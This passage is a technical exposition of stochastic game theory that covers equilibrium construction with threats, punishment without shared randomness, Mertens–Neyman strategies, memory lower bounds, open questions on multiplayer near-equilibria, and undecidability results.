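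No player can gain by deviating from the plan. A pure deviation by one player may first depart from the plan at infinitely many histories, but these are countable, and no play contains more than one. Plays without a departure are as likely as before. If the player departs at state v by moving to w, the coalition then holds them to their value at w. This is at most their value at v, because the player owns v and can choose to move to w. The plan already gave them at least their value at v, so they gain nothing from any single departure, and therefore nothing in total.

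For example, suppose a player deviates from the plan after either of two histories. The first has probability 1/4, and there the plan gives the player 0.5 but the value is 0.3. The second has probability 1/8, and there both are 0.2. Deviating after the first history lowers the player's expected payoff by at least 1/4 · (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05, and deviating after the second cannot raise it.

This argument doesn't limit the memory that the plan uses. If the objectives are omega-regular and the plan needs only finite memory, the threats add a finite amount. For other prefix-independent objectives, the plan and the punishments may both need infinite memory, but the construction still gives a pure equilibrium in every finite turn-based game. For example, consider the one-player game in which the player must visit a state with negative reward infinitely often while keeping the average reward at 0 or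 above. With one player, an equilibrium is an optimal strategy, so every equilibrium of this game needs infinite memory.

The earlier proof by Chatterjee and colleagues failed because it attached threats to any set of optimal strategies, even when the resulting plan was not favourable. In Ummels and Wojtczak's counterexample, player 1 plans to pick an ending where only player 0 wins, although player 1 could pick one where both win. Player 1's value at that state is 1 and the plan gives 0, so the plan is not favourable. No threat can deter player 1 from deviating, because the deviation ends the game before player 0 can respond.

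By contrast, strategies that stay optimal after every history they allow always form a favourable plan. Both players have such strategies in every finite turn-based two-player zero-sum game with a prefix-independent objective.

### Punishing a player without a shared coin

In a turn-based game, the punishing coalition can use a pure strategy, so each member can carry out their part alone. In a concurrent game, the punishers may have to randomise to stay unpredictable. To make a random choice together, they need a source of randomness that all of them can see and the deviator cannot. Henzinger and Thejaswini point out that without such a source, we can't treat the punishers as a single player.

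*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that have to move an object past a sliding door. In each round, each robot pushes left or right while an opponent opens one side. If both robots push towards the open side, they win. If both push towards the closed side, they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks.

With a shared coin, the robots always push the same way and succeed with probability 1/2 per round, so they eventually win with probability 1. If each tosses its own coin, a round ends in success with probability 1/4 and in a breakage with probability 1/2. The robots then win with probability

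(1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3,

and Brice and colleagues report that no other pair of independent strategies guarantees more.

Suppose that the robots are two players punishing a third, who controls the door and wins if the object doesn't get through. The third player can guarantee only a winning probability of 0 alone, because if they had to commit to a strategy first, the robots could always push towards a side that the door keeps opening with positive probability. But in an equilibrium the third player deviates against strategies that the punishers have already fixed, and can then win with probability at least 2/3. The threat construction relies on a property of two-player zero-sum games, where the probability a player can guarantee by committing first equals the probability they can achieve by replying. In this game, the other two players cannot enforce a plan that gives the third player a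 winning probability of 1/2, even though that is more than the third player can guarantee alone.

Sometimes the punishers can get as close as they like to perfect punishment but never achieve it. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, give an example with a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides while the opponent scans one of them. A robot that crosses alone succeeds unless the opponent scans it, in which case the team tries again. If both cross, they collide and lose. With a shared coin, the robots choose who crosses and win with probability 1. Without one, each can cross with a small probability q, which gives a winning probability of

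q(1 − q)/(q(1 − q) + q²) = 1 − q.

With q = 1%, the robots win with probability 99%, but they can't reach 100%. If only one robot might cross in a given round, the opponent scans that one, and if both might cross, they may collide. So this kind of threat cannot deter a player from deviating if following the plan would give that player exactly 0, although it can support an ε-equilibrium.

Punishers don't need more memory when they lack a shared coin, at least when they want to reach certain states. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* proves that a team that can win with a probability above a given threshold can do so with memoryless strategies. The usual proof for two players relies on the equality that fails here, so Brice and colleagues had to find a different proof. But the punishment is harder to compute without a shared coin. Deciding whether a team can win with probability 1 is NP-complete,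 whereas it takes polynomial time with a shared coin.

### Changing the discount rate as results come in

Against a hostile opponent, a player needs a strategy that works whatever the opponent does. Blackwell and Ferguson found one for the Big Match. In 1981, Mertens and Neyman found a method that works in every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game with long-run average payoffs. The player acts as if later rewards counted for less, and keeps adjusting the discount rate based on the results so far.

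Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the game with discount rate λ, the reward at stage t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t − 1). The weights add up to 1, and a smaller λ means a more patient player. Let v_λ(z) be the value of this game from state z. The value v_λ(z) converges to a limit v(z) as λ tends to 0, by a theorem of Bewley and Kohlberg. This limit is the value of the game with long-run average rewards.

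For each rate λ the player has an optimal memoryless strategy, but fixing one small λ may not work. In the Big Match, the optimal strategy for rate λ is to predict 1 with probability λ/(1 + λ) at every stage. Like every memoryless strategy in that game, it guarantees nothing in the long run.

Mertens and Neyman's player therefore keeps a score s, which starts at a large number M and never falls below it. At each stage, the player does the following.

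1. Set the discount rate to λ = 1/(s · (ln s)²).
2. Play the optimal mixture of actions for the game with that rate.
3. After seeing the reward x and the next state z′, add x − v_λ(z′) + ε/2 to the score.

The rate is about 1/48,000 at a score of 1,000 and about 1/191,000,000 at a score of a million. The player becomes more patient after good results and cares more about immediate rewards after bad ones.

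Hansen and colleagues use a version in which the score moves at random but changes by the same amount on average, and their proof explains why the method works. Since the player's mixture is optimal for rate λ, the expected value of λx + (1 − λ)v_λ(z′) is at least v_λ(z). Rearranging this, and writing E for expected values, gives

E[v_λ(z′)] − v_λ(z) + λ · E[x − v_λ(z′)] ≥ 0.

If the rewards fall short of the next state's value, the player must on average be moving to better states. If the rewards exceed it, the player may be moving to worse states, but the score is rising.

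The proof combines the player's position and score in a single number,

Y = v_λ(z) − 1/ln s.

λ is the derivative of −1/ln s, so when the score changes by a small amount c, the second part of Y changes by about λc. By the inequality above, the expected change in Y at each stage is at least λε/2, apart from small errors caused by the discount rate changing with the score. If M is large enough, at least a quarter of this amount remains after the errors, so Y rises by at least λε/8 on average. Y is therefore a submartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never below its current value.

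The expected value of Y never falls below its starting level, so the expected value of the player's position stays above v(z₁) − ε/8 at every stage, where z₁ is the initial state. Y also can't exceed 1, so its total expected rise is bounded. Each stage at which the score is at its minimum M adds at least λ(M)ε/8 to that rise, where λ(M) is the discount rate at score M, so the expected number of such stages is finite.

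The player's score can be used to bound the total reward from below. Away from the minimum score, the reward at each stage equals, at least on average, the value of the next state, minus ε/2, plus the change in the score. The score never ends below its starting level, so the changes add up to at least 0. The total reward is therefore at least the sum of the values, minus ε/2 per stage, minus the number of stages at the minimum. The number of stages at the minimum is negligible in a long game. The errors total less than ε per stage, so the player's expected average reward is above v(z₁) − ε in every long enough game, and the player doesn't need to know the game's length. Mertens and Neyman's original strategy is also ε-optimal when the payoff is the limit inferior of the averages.

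Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy follows the same pattern, with the reserve acting as the score. With a reserve of r, their player predicts 1 with probability 1/(r + 1)². This is the optimal choice for discount rate 1/((r + 1)² − 1), which is 1/99 for a reserve of 9. Their strategy works with a much smaller starting value than the general proof requires. To guarantee an average of 0.4 in the Big Match, their player starts with a reserve of 4. The general proof requires 1/ln M to be at most ε/8, which for ε = 0.1 means a starting score above 10^34.

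### Strategies that exist without a description

In Mertens and Neyman's strategy, the player computes the next mixture of actions from the current state and one number. Determinacy theorems cover far more objectives but don't provide such a rule. Martin, and Maitra and Sudderth, proved that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with a Borel objective has a value. In turn-based games, both players also have pure ε-optimal strategies, even if there are infinitely many states. Each of these strategies is a function from histories to moves, and it may have no shorter description than an infinite table.

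A simpler case shows how one can prove that a strategy exists without finding it. Take a turn-based game without chance where one player wants to reach a target. If that player cannot force a win from the current position, the opponent can always keep play among positions where this remains true. One of the two therefore has a winning strategy. But to play this way, the opponent must know from which positions the player cannot force a win. The opponent can identify them in a finite game by working backwards from the target, but in an infinite game there may be no procedure for doing so.

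Determinacy theorems also do not establish how much memory a player needs. In countable games with a co-Büchi objective, they guarantee that an ε-optimal strategy exists even where a clock combined with any finite memory is not enough.

They are still useful inside other proofs. For example, the step from randomised to pure deviations needs a near-best pure strategy in an infinite tree, but any such strategy works.

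### How to rule out every finite machine

To prove that a player needs infinite memory, we have to show that every finite machine fails. The usual method is to fix an arbitrary machine, combine it with the game into a finite process, and show that the machine fails because its memory is finite. The strategy played in reply can be different for each machine.

If the machine randomises, the weak point is usually its smallest positive probability. Suppose the combined process has N states and every positive probability in it is at least p. If some event remains possible from every state, then from any state it happens within N steps with probability at least p^N. The probability that it has not happened after kN steps is therefore at most

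(1 − p^N)^k.

Henzinger and Thejaswini use this bound to show how quickly a stopping game ends. An opponent can also use it to work out how long to wait. In Simplified Bad Match with ten states and p = 1/2, after about 47,000 rounds the probability is at least 99% that the player has either been hit by a snowball or will never run again. The opponent can then stop throwing for good.

A player with infinite memory or a clock can avoid this by using smaller and smaller probabilities, so the proofs that a clock is not enough instead add up the player's risks.

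If nothing is random, we look for a repetition instead. A machine with n memory states that sees the same game state n + 1 times in a row must be in the same memory state twice, and from then on it repeats itself. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) uses this argument in a game with three players, Circle, Square and Diamond. Each player has an energy objective, which is to keep their running total of rewards from ever falling below 0. An earlier version of the result appears in *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023).

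Circle moves first and sends play to either Square or Diamond. That player can return play to Circle or let it continue to a final stage. Each return gives all three players one unit of energy. In the final stage, Circle can go round a loop that takes one unit from each player every time, or leave and end the game. Square and Diamond always have the same amount of energy, and Circle enters the final stage with one unit more than they have.

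Circle can therefore win and make the other two lose, but only by going round the loop exactly as many times as Circle has units. The others survive if Circle goes round one time fewer, and Circle loses as well if it goes round one time more.

There is a subgame-perfect equilibrium where this happens. Circle sends play to Diamond, who lets it continue, and Circle then goes round the loop the right number of times. If Diamond returns the move instead, Circle turns to Square, who lets play continue. Square and Diamond lose either way, so neither has a reason to return the move. (If Circle turned to Diamond every time, Diamond could return the move forever and win.)

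Suppose the players do this with a machine that has n memory states. Square and Diamond must lose after every return, because otherwise one of them would gain by returning the move. After n returns they have n units each, so Circle has to go round the loop more than n times. By then the machine has repeated a memory state, so Circle never leaves the loop and loses too. Circle would do better by leaving at once, which contradicts subgame perfection.

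In equilibrium play, nobody ever returns the move, and Circle needs only a fixed number of loops. The strategy needs infinite memory only for histories that never occur in equilibrium play. In the six-player game with the monitors, by contrast, player 0 has to count during equilibrium play.

If we drop subgame perfection, Circle can threaten to stay in the loop forever, even though Circle would lose too. This threat takes no memory. Brice proves that finite memory is enough to achieve every Nash equilibrium outcome in an energy game. Every infinite play visits some state twice with each winner having at least as much energy the second time. The players can repeat the stretch between these visits forever without turning a winner into a loser, and they can use memoryless strategies to punish any loser who deviates.

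## Do near-equilibria always exist when three or more players care about the long run?

In finite turn-based games with prefix-independent objectives, players can build an equilibrium from a suitable plan and threats. For games where players move simultaneously and care about long-run averages, mathematicians have proved that near-equilibria exist in every finite two-player game and in some classes of games with three or more players. Whether they exist in all finite games with three or more players was still an open question in November 2026, according to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026).

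Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium* makes the question precise. For any ε > 0, is there one strategy for each player such that nobody gains more than ε by deviating, in any long enough finite game or any discounted game with patient enough players? The payoffs must also be roughly the same in all these games. We call such a set of strategies a near-equilibrium.

We have to allow an error because player 1 has no optimal strategy in the Big Match, so that game has no exact equilibrium. In a near-equilibrium with error ε below 1/4, player 1's strategy must guarantee a positive payoff, which no finite machine can do without a clock. With three or more players, it is not known whether a near-equilibrium always exists, even when strategies can use unlimited memory.

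### Why discounted equilibria break down

With discounting, every finite game has a memoryless equilibrium, but making the players more and more patient does not always produce a near-equilibrium for the long run. *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) describes a three-player game where this method fails.

At every stage, each player continues or quits. While everyone continues, they all earn 0. Once anyone quits, the players receive fixed payoffs from that stage on.

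| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the players arranged in a circle, a lone quitter gets 1, the next player gets 3 and the previous player gets 0. Each player therefore wants the player before them to quit.

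Suppose the discount rate is 1%. In one equilibrium, each player quits with probability just under 1% at every stage and expects a payoff of about 0.99. As the discount rate falls, the probability of quitting falls in proportion. In the limit, everyone continues forever and gets 0, although any player could get 1 by quitting.

Keeping the quitting probability at 1% and dropping the discounting doesn't give a near-equilibrium either. Each player then expects about 1.33, but a player who never quits gets about 1.50. In the discounted game, the lower value of later payoffs cancelled out this advantage of waiting.

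### Taking turns

The game does have an equilibrium in which the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, player 2 at the second and player 3 at the third, and then the cycle repeats. At each stage, the other two players continue.

The game ends on player 1's turn with probability 1/2, on player 2's with probability 1/4 and on player 3's with probability 1/8. With the remaining probability of 1/8, the cycle starts again. Player 2 gets 3, 1 or 0 depending on whose turn ends the game, so player 2's expected payoff g at the start satisfies

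g = 3/2 + 1/4 + 0 + g/8,

and therefore g = 2. In the same way, players 1 and 3 each expect 1. We write these payoffs as (1, 2, 1). If player 1 doesn't quit, the same calculation with player 2 going first gives (1, 1, 2). Each player's options at the first stage are then worth the following.

| Player | Quit | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 · 3 + 1/2 · 1 = 2 |
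| 3 | 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1 | 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 2 = 1 |

No player can gain by deviating at this stage or, by symmetry, at any other stage. A player could also deviate infinitely often, for instance by never quitting. But the other two would still end the game with probability 1, so deviating forever is no better than deviating for a long time.

The players only need to know whose turn it is, which takes three memory states. So this game shows that memoryless strategies can be too weak, but not that players need infinite memory.

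A player can also spread their turn over several stages, as long as the total probability of quitting during the turn is 1/2. For example, player 1 could quit with probability about 29% at each of two stages, or with a tiny probability at each of many stages. Throughout the turn, player 1's expected payoff stays at 1, while player 2's falls from 2 to 1 and player 3's rises from 1 to 2.

### Why no memoryless strategies come close

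Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 quit with fixed probabilities p, q and r at every stage. Player 1 gets 1 by quitting unless player 3 quits at the same time, so quitting is worth 1 − r. Never quitting is worth

r(3 − 2q)/(q + r − qr),

if players 2 and 3 don't both continue forever. Comparing the two, we find that player 1 is willing to quit only if

q ≥ r(2 + r)/(1 + r²),

and the right-hand side is at least 1.5r. So if all three players sometimes quit, player 2's probability must be at least 1.5 times player 3's, player 3's at least 1.5 times player 1's, and player 1's at least 1.5 times player 2's. Going round the circle, player 2's probability would have to be at least 3.375 times itself.

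The remaining cases also fail. If nobody quits, anyone can gain by quitting. If only player 1 quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting first. If players 1 and 2 sometimes quit but player 3 never does, player 2 does better by waiting for player 1 to quit. The same arguments cover every other case once the players are rotated.

Lowering the quitting probabilities doesn't remove the gains from deviating. When the probabilities are small, dividing all three by 1,000 makes the game about 1,000 times longer but hardly changes who is likely to quit first. There is therefore a fixed amount that at least one player can gain by deviating, whatever memoryless strategies the players use.

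### How the two-player problem was solved

Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that near-equilibria exist in two-player absorbing games, where play can leave only one of the states. Vieille extended this to all finite two-player games in two papers published in 2000. Either player can punish the other with the kind of strategy Mertens and Neyman constructed. The difficulty is finding a plan that gives both players at least as much as they would get by deviating and then being punished.

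In *Two-Player Stochastic Games I*, Vieille first shifts the payoffs so that player 1's are always negative and player 2's are always positive, which doesn't change either player's incentives. Vieille then simplifies the game in three steps.

1. In some groups of states, the players can move around forever and earn long-run averages that neither would give up for a deviation followed by punishment. The proof turns each such group into a final state that pays those averages.
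2. The players can agree to leave certain other groups in a particular way, again without either preferring to deviate and be punished. The proof replaces each of these groups with a chance move to the states where the players would go next.
3. All rewards outside the final states become 0.

In the simplified game, only the final state matters. Player 2 gets a positive payoff in every final state and has a memoryless strategy that ends the game with probability 1 whatever player 1 does. Any payoffs possible in a near-equilibrium of this game are also possible in a near-equilibrium of the original. *Two-player stochastic games II* completes the proof by showing that every simplified game has near-equilibria.

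*A Proof of the Vieille Result Using a Kind of Discount Factor* (2011) gives an alternative to this second part. It penalizes player 2 for delay, which encourages them to end the game. According to the paper, the proof is highly unlikely to extend to three players.

Part of the first step works for any number of players. *Solvable states in n-player stochastic games* (2000) proves that every finite game has at least one group of states where the players can stay in this way, so near-equilibria exist for at least one starting state. The result does not cover every starting state.

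*Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that two-player near-equilibria exist for all prefix-independent payoffs, not only long-run averages, if the payoffs are bounded and Borel-measurable (a very mild condition). The paper also cites a theorem that near-equilibria exist for such payoffs with any number of players if the game has only one state.

### How players detect deviations from random play

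When a plan involves randomising, a deviation can look like chance. Players can still punish anyone who takes an action the plan never allows, and they can test statistically whether long-run frequencies or average payoffs stay close to what the plan predicts.

Suppose player 1 should toss a fair coin at each of 10,000 stages, and passes a test if between 4,800 and 5,200 of the tosses are heads. An honest player passes with probability about 99.99%. A player who chooses heads 55% of the time gets about 5,500 heads and almost certainly fails. Choosing heads 51% of the time usually goes unnoticed, but such a small change has little effect on the payoffs.

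Vieille uses both checks when the players stay in a group of states forever. From some stage on, each player compares the other's average payoff so far with the planned one. An honest player is unlikely ever to fail. A deviator either passes forever and earns no more than about the planned average, or fails and is held by punishment to no more than that. Tracking an average over the whole play requires a running total and a count of the stages, both of which can grow without limit.

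These tests work only if the players take an action often enough. If one player can end the game alone, the others see this happen at most once, so they can't tell whether that player used the right probability. The player whose turn it is in the three-player cycle must therefore be indifferent between quitting and continuing.

If it takes two players to end the game, each can check how often the other acts. Suppose each takes a certain action with probability 1/1,000, and the game ends when both take it at the same stage. The game then lasts a million stages on average, during which each player takes the action about 1,000 times. Lowering the probability gives the players even more observations before the game ends.

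### Three players and one active state

Solan proved in 1999 that near-equilibria exist in every three-player absorbing game. He first changed the game by capping each player's reward before the end at the lowest payoff the other two can hold that player to. With this cap, a player never has to be promised more than their payoff after the end of the game. Solan then took a memoryless equilibrium of the changed game for each discount rate and examined what happens as the rate tends to 0.

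A discounted payoff in the modified game is a weighted average,

α · (reward before the end) + (1 − α) · (payoff after the end),

where α is the discounted weight of the stages before the end. Solan distinguishes three cases.

- If the limiting strategies end the game with probability 1, the players can more or less repeat them at every stage.
- If the limiting strategies never end the game and α tends to 1, the players can follow them forever and punish deviations.
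- If the limiting strategies never end the game but α tends to a number below 1, the players must reintroduce some chance of ending it.

The cyclic game belongs to the third case. In the discounted equilibrium described above, the game ends with probability of about three times the discount rate at each stage. The limit of α is therefore 1/4, and each player expects

1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 4/3 = 1.

Each player's average payoff after the end is 4/3, more than the 1 they would get by quitting alone. Whenever the limiting payoffs after the end are at least this good for everyone in a three-player game of this kind, the players can take turns as before. General three-player absorbing games may have other ways to end, including some that take two players. A combinatorial argument shows that if taking turns doesn't work, the players can combine these other ways into a suitable plan.

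The same method, without the combinatorial argument, proves that near-equilibria exist in absorbing games between two teams of any size in which teammates have the same payoffs.

In all these near-equilibria, the players can stay close to fixed memoryless strategies, rarely depart from them, and punish anyone who fails a test. Even the three-player cycle fits this description if each turn consists of many stages with a tiny probability of quitting at each. But Solan and Vieille found a four-player game in which no near-equilibrium has this form, so proofs that start from a limit of memoryless equilibria may not work in general.

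### Four or more players who can quit

Their example is a quitting game. As in the cyclic game, each player can only continue or quit at each stage, the game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit at that stage. If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0.

With three players, there is always a near-equilibrium that is either memoryless or has at most one player who might quit at each stage. *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017) notes that neither form is enough in Solan and Vieille's four-player game, although near-equilibria exist there. According to *ε-Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2011), the simplest equilibrium in that game alternates between two sets of quitting probabilities, so the players need only one bit of memory.

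Solan and Vieille proved in 2001 that near-equilibria exist in quitting games with any number of players if a lone quitter always gets 1 and someone who quits together with others gets at most 1. As Solan explains, the proof replaces the rest of the game with a vector w of promised payoffs, which the players receive if everyone continues at the current stage. In this one-stage game, the players always have strategies from which no one can gain much by deviating and which end the game with probability at least ε.

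The next step in the proof is to find an infinite sequence of payoff vectors in which each vector results from play at one stage when the next vector is the promise. This is harder than working backwards from a given promise, because the play has no last stage. A compactness argument shows that such a sequence exists.

A player might still make a small gain at every stage, and these gains could add up. Solan and Vieille show that either the total gain stays small or some player can quit alone and give everyone at least 1. In the second case, there is a memoryless near-equilibrium. In either case, the strategies can repeat in a cycle, so finite memory is enough for any given ε, although the cycle may get longer as ε gets smaller.

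Without the conditions on payoffs, we don't know whether near-equilibria always exist, but we do know more about what they would look like. If a quitting game has them for every ε, *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2020) reports that at least one of three kinds must be available for all small ε:

- Every player uses a memoryless strategy.
- One player quits for certain at the first stage, and the others punish that player if they don't.
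- The game ends with probability 1, and nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating at any single stage.

An outside source of randomness makes the problem easier. In 2002 Solan and Vieille proved that every finite stochastic game has near-equilibria if a device can send each player private recommendations at every stage. The device reveals everyone's recommendations one stage later, so the players can detect disobedience without statistical tests. In quitting games, a public random number at each stage is enough, and the players can use it to agree on who might quit next.

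### Results from 2025 and 2026

Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, prove that near-equilibria exist in a large class of absorbing games with any number of players. In these games, every player earns 0 until the game ends and gets a positive payoff when it does. The theorem also requires a condition on which combinations of actions let the game continue.

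Suppose two players each choose "stay" or "move", and the game can end only if both move. The other three combinations let it continue, and in a two-by-two table they form an L rather than a rectangle. The players can end the game by moving together, which they can monitor statistically. Two combinations are connected if they differ in only one player's action, and the theorem covers games in which no connected group of continuing combinations forms a rectangle. It leaves out quitting games because they have only one continuing combination, and a single cell counts as a rectangle.

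The proof divides play into blocks. Each block has a vector of payoffs promised to the players if the game doesn't end during that block. The players choose how to play by comparing these promises with what each could get by ending the game alone.

1. If someone would rather end the game whatever continuing actions the players use, the players follow an equilibrium of a one-stage game, which ends the game with positive probability.
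2. If everyone is willing to continue and one player is exactly indifferent, that player ends the game with a small probability.
3. If everyone strictly prefers to continue, the players use a joint way of ending the game, with just enough probability to make someone indifferent.

The proof works backwards, starting with a promise of the highest possible payoff to everyone after the last block. The players almost certainly won't have to keep that promise if the game almost certainly ends before then. But the probability of ending might shrink so quickly from block to block that the total stays too low. The proof prevents this by making small corrections to the promises, and it keeps the sum of these corrections below a fixed error. The players can carry out the plan with finite memory because there are finitely many blocks of fixed length and memoryless punishments are enough in these games.

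Solan and Vieille don't know how to combine their method with an earlier one for certain games with a single rectangular group. They also leave open what happens if some final payoffs are negative, if the players earn rewards before the end, or if play can move among several states before it ends.

A later result concerns stopping games, which are like quitting games except that random events, observed by everyone, can change the payoffs from stage to stage. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) proves that every three-player stopping game has near-equilibria if the payoffs are integrable, which rules out extremely large expected values. With more players, the proof also requires the events to keep supplying enough randomness. An endless series of fair coin tosses is enough, because the players can use future tosses in place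 of a public random number. Coins that become so biased that, from some point on, they almost certainly all land on the same side are not enough.

Four-player quitting games have no such events, so this theorem doesn't cover them. Simon and colleagues don't know whether it extends to all stopping games with more than three players.

*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) allows randomised strategies that break a rule of the standard model, which is that the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. The question is still open for strategies that follow this rule.

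Near-equilibria can fail to exist in a closely related setting, where players can stop at any moment in continuous time rather than only at separate stages. Two-player games of this kind still have near-equilibria under mild conditions, but Simon and colleagues cite a three-player game that has none, even though its payoffs never change with time.

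## Which questions become undecidable?

Every finite turn-based game with omega-regular objectives has an equilibrium, but every player may lose in it. Suppose player 1 can either end the game, in which case both players lose, or hand the move to player 2, who chooses between an ending where both win and one where both lose. If player 1 ends the game and player 2 would have chosen the losing ending, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. The game has another equilibrium, in which player 1 hands over the move and player 2 chooses the ending where both win. Ummels and Wojtczak point out that an earlier algorithm for finding equilibria can return an equilibrium where everyone loses even when there is another where everyone wins.

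It is therefore more useful to look for an equilibrium with particular payoffs. Given a game and lower and upper bounds on each player's probability of winning, the constrained existence problem is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium keeps every player within their bounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoffs, so it is enough to compute the value. With ten players, no algorithm can solve the problem, even if the only requirement is that player 0 wins with probability 1.

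### Turning a program into a game

The proof uses two-counter machines. Each is a program with finitely many lines and two counters, which hold whole numbers and start at 0. A line can add 1 to a counter and then go to a specified line. It can also test whether a counter is 0. If it is, the program goes to one line; otherwise, it subtracts 1 from the counter and goes to another. The program halts when it reaches a line with no instruction. These machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts.

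Here is a small example.

1. Add 1 to counter 1 and go to line 2.
2. Add 1 to counter 2 and go to line 3.
3. If counter 1 is 0, halt. Otherwise subtract 1 from counter 1 and go to line 1.

This program never halts, because counter 1 is always 1 when it reaches line 3.

Ummels and Wojtczak turn any such program into a game between player 0, player 1 and eight monitors. It works like the six-player game, but it has no safe exit, and each counter has its own counting gadget and four monitors. If no monitor quits, play enters each of the two gadgets with probability 1/4 and goes on to the next round with probability 1/2. Player 0 represents a counter value of i by reaching the marked state in that counter's gadget with probability 2^(−i). Player 1 chooses the instructions. The game graph has separate states for each line of the program, so the players don't have to remember the current line.

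The monitors' bets depend on the latest instruction. The monitors are indifferent between staying and quitting only if player 0 halves the probability when the program adds 1 to a counter, doubles it when the program subtracts 1, and otherwise keeps it the same. For the example program, player 0 needs the following probabilities.

| Round | Latest instruction | Counters | Gadget 1 | Gadget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
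| 0 | None | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Add 1 to counter 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | Add 1 to counter 2 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Subtract 1 from counter 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | Add 1 to counter 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | Add 1 to counter 2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 6 | Subtract 1 from counter 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1/4 |

Player 1 has a real choice only when the program tests a counter. If player 1 declares that the counter is 0, the next gadget leads directly to the marked state, and the monitors are indifferent only if the probability in the previous round was also 1. In round 3 of the example, that probability was 1/2, so falsely declaring 0 would give some monitor a reason to quit. If player 1 subtracts from a counter that is already 0, player 0 would have to double a probability of 1, which is impossible. Players 0 and 1 both lose if a monitor quits.

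Player 1 also must not randomise between the two branches, because the game would then follow two different computations. Ummels and Wojtczak choose the payoffs so that, if player 0 wins with probability 1, player 1 wins with probability at least 1/4 after declaring a counter to be 0 and at most 1/6 after subtracting, so player 1 is never willing to mix the two. The higher probability gives player 1 a reason to declare a counter to be 0 when it isn't, but the monitors can threaten to quit as soon as play departs from the program's correct computation.

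### How halting decides the equilibrium

If the program never halts, the players can follow it forever. Player 0 sets the right probabilities, no monitor gains by quitting, and player 0 wins with probability 1.

If the program halts, play that follows it can reach a dead end where player 0 loses. For a program that halts after 19 steps, this happens only about once in a million games, but it still keeps player 0's probability of winning below 1. Any equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1 has to follow the program exactly, so no such equilibrium exists if the program halts.

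An algorithm for the constrained existence problem would therefore also decide whether any given program halts. The proof rules out even a procedure that only has to confirm every "yes" answer and may run forever when the answer is "no". We can confirm that a program halts by running it, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts.

The equilibrium that follows the program is pure, so the problem is also undecidable for pure strategies. In that case nine players are enough, because nobody can randomise between instructions and one player can replace both player 0 and player 1. Henzinger and Thejaswini observe that these are all stopping games, so endless plays don't cause the undecidability either. The number of players may matter, since Ummels and Wojtczak thought it plausible that the problem is decidable for two players.

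### Why a limit to finite memory does not help

If the players must use finite memory, a computer can confirm every "yes" answer. For pure strategies, it lists all combinations of finite machines, starting with the smallest, and checks each one by solving a finite Markov chain and a finite MDP for each player. This search eventually finds a suitable equilibrium if one exists, and otherwise runs forever.

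Since non-halting programs have no such search, the previous proof can't work for finite memory. Ummels and Wojtczak instead build a game that has the desired finite-memory equilibrium exactly when the program halts. They replace the dead end with an ending in which player 0 can win, so halting no longer makes player 0 lose. If the program halts, player 0 has to set only finitely many different probabilities, which takes finite memory.

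Ummels and Wojtczak also have to make sure that finite memory fails whenever the program runs forever. It might not fail in the original game. If we delete line 2 of the example and go straight from line 1 to line 3, counter 1 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and player 0 can follow this with finite memory. They therefore add a third counter, which goes up by 1 at every step and has four monitors of its own. Player 0 now has to halve a probability forever unless the program halts. This brings the number of players to 14, or 13 for pure strategies.

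The argument relies on deterministic memory updates. A machine with random updates can halve a probability forever using two memory states, so the third counter would not stop it.

The result also means that no computable function bounds the memory these equilibria need. If one did, a computer could check the finitely many pure strategies within the bound and answer "no" if none worked. For parity objectives in one-player games with hidden states, the finite-memory problem is decidable because memory can be bounded by 2^(3dn) states.

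The constrained existence problem can be undecidable even in games where finite memory is enough for every Nash equilibrium outcome. Brice proves this for energy games, in which each player tries to keep a running total from falling below 0. For Nash equilibria in these games, a computer can confirm every "yes" answer. The problem is also undecidable for subgame-perfect equilibria, which can need infinite memory in these games, and Brice leaves open whether a computer can confirm every "yes" answer for them.

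### Other versions of the problem

If a PCTL formula replaces the monitors, the same construction gives an undecidable problem with only one player, who has to satisfy the formula. Such formulas are called branching-time objectives because they can impose a condition after every history, across all the ways play might continue.

Brázdil, Brožek, Forejt and Kučera proved in 2006 that no algorithm can decide whether a player in an MDP can satisfy a given PCTL formula. Ummels and Wojtczak strengthened this result by using the same formula for every program and varying only the MDP, which shows that the problem is undecidable even for that one formula.

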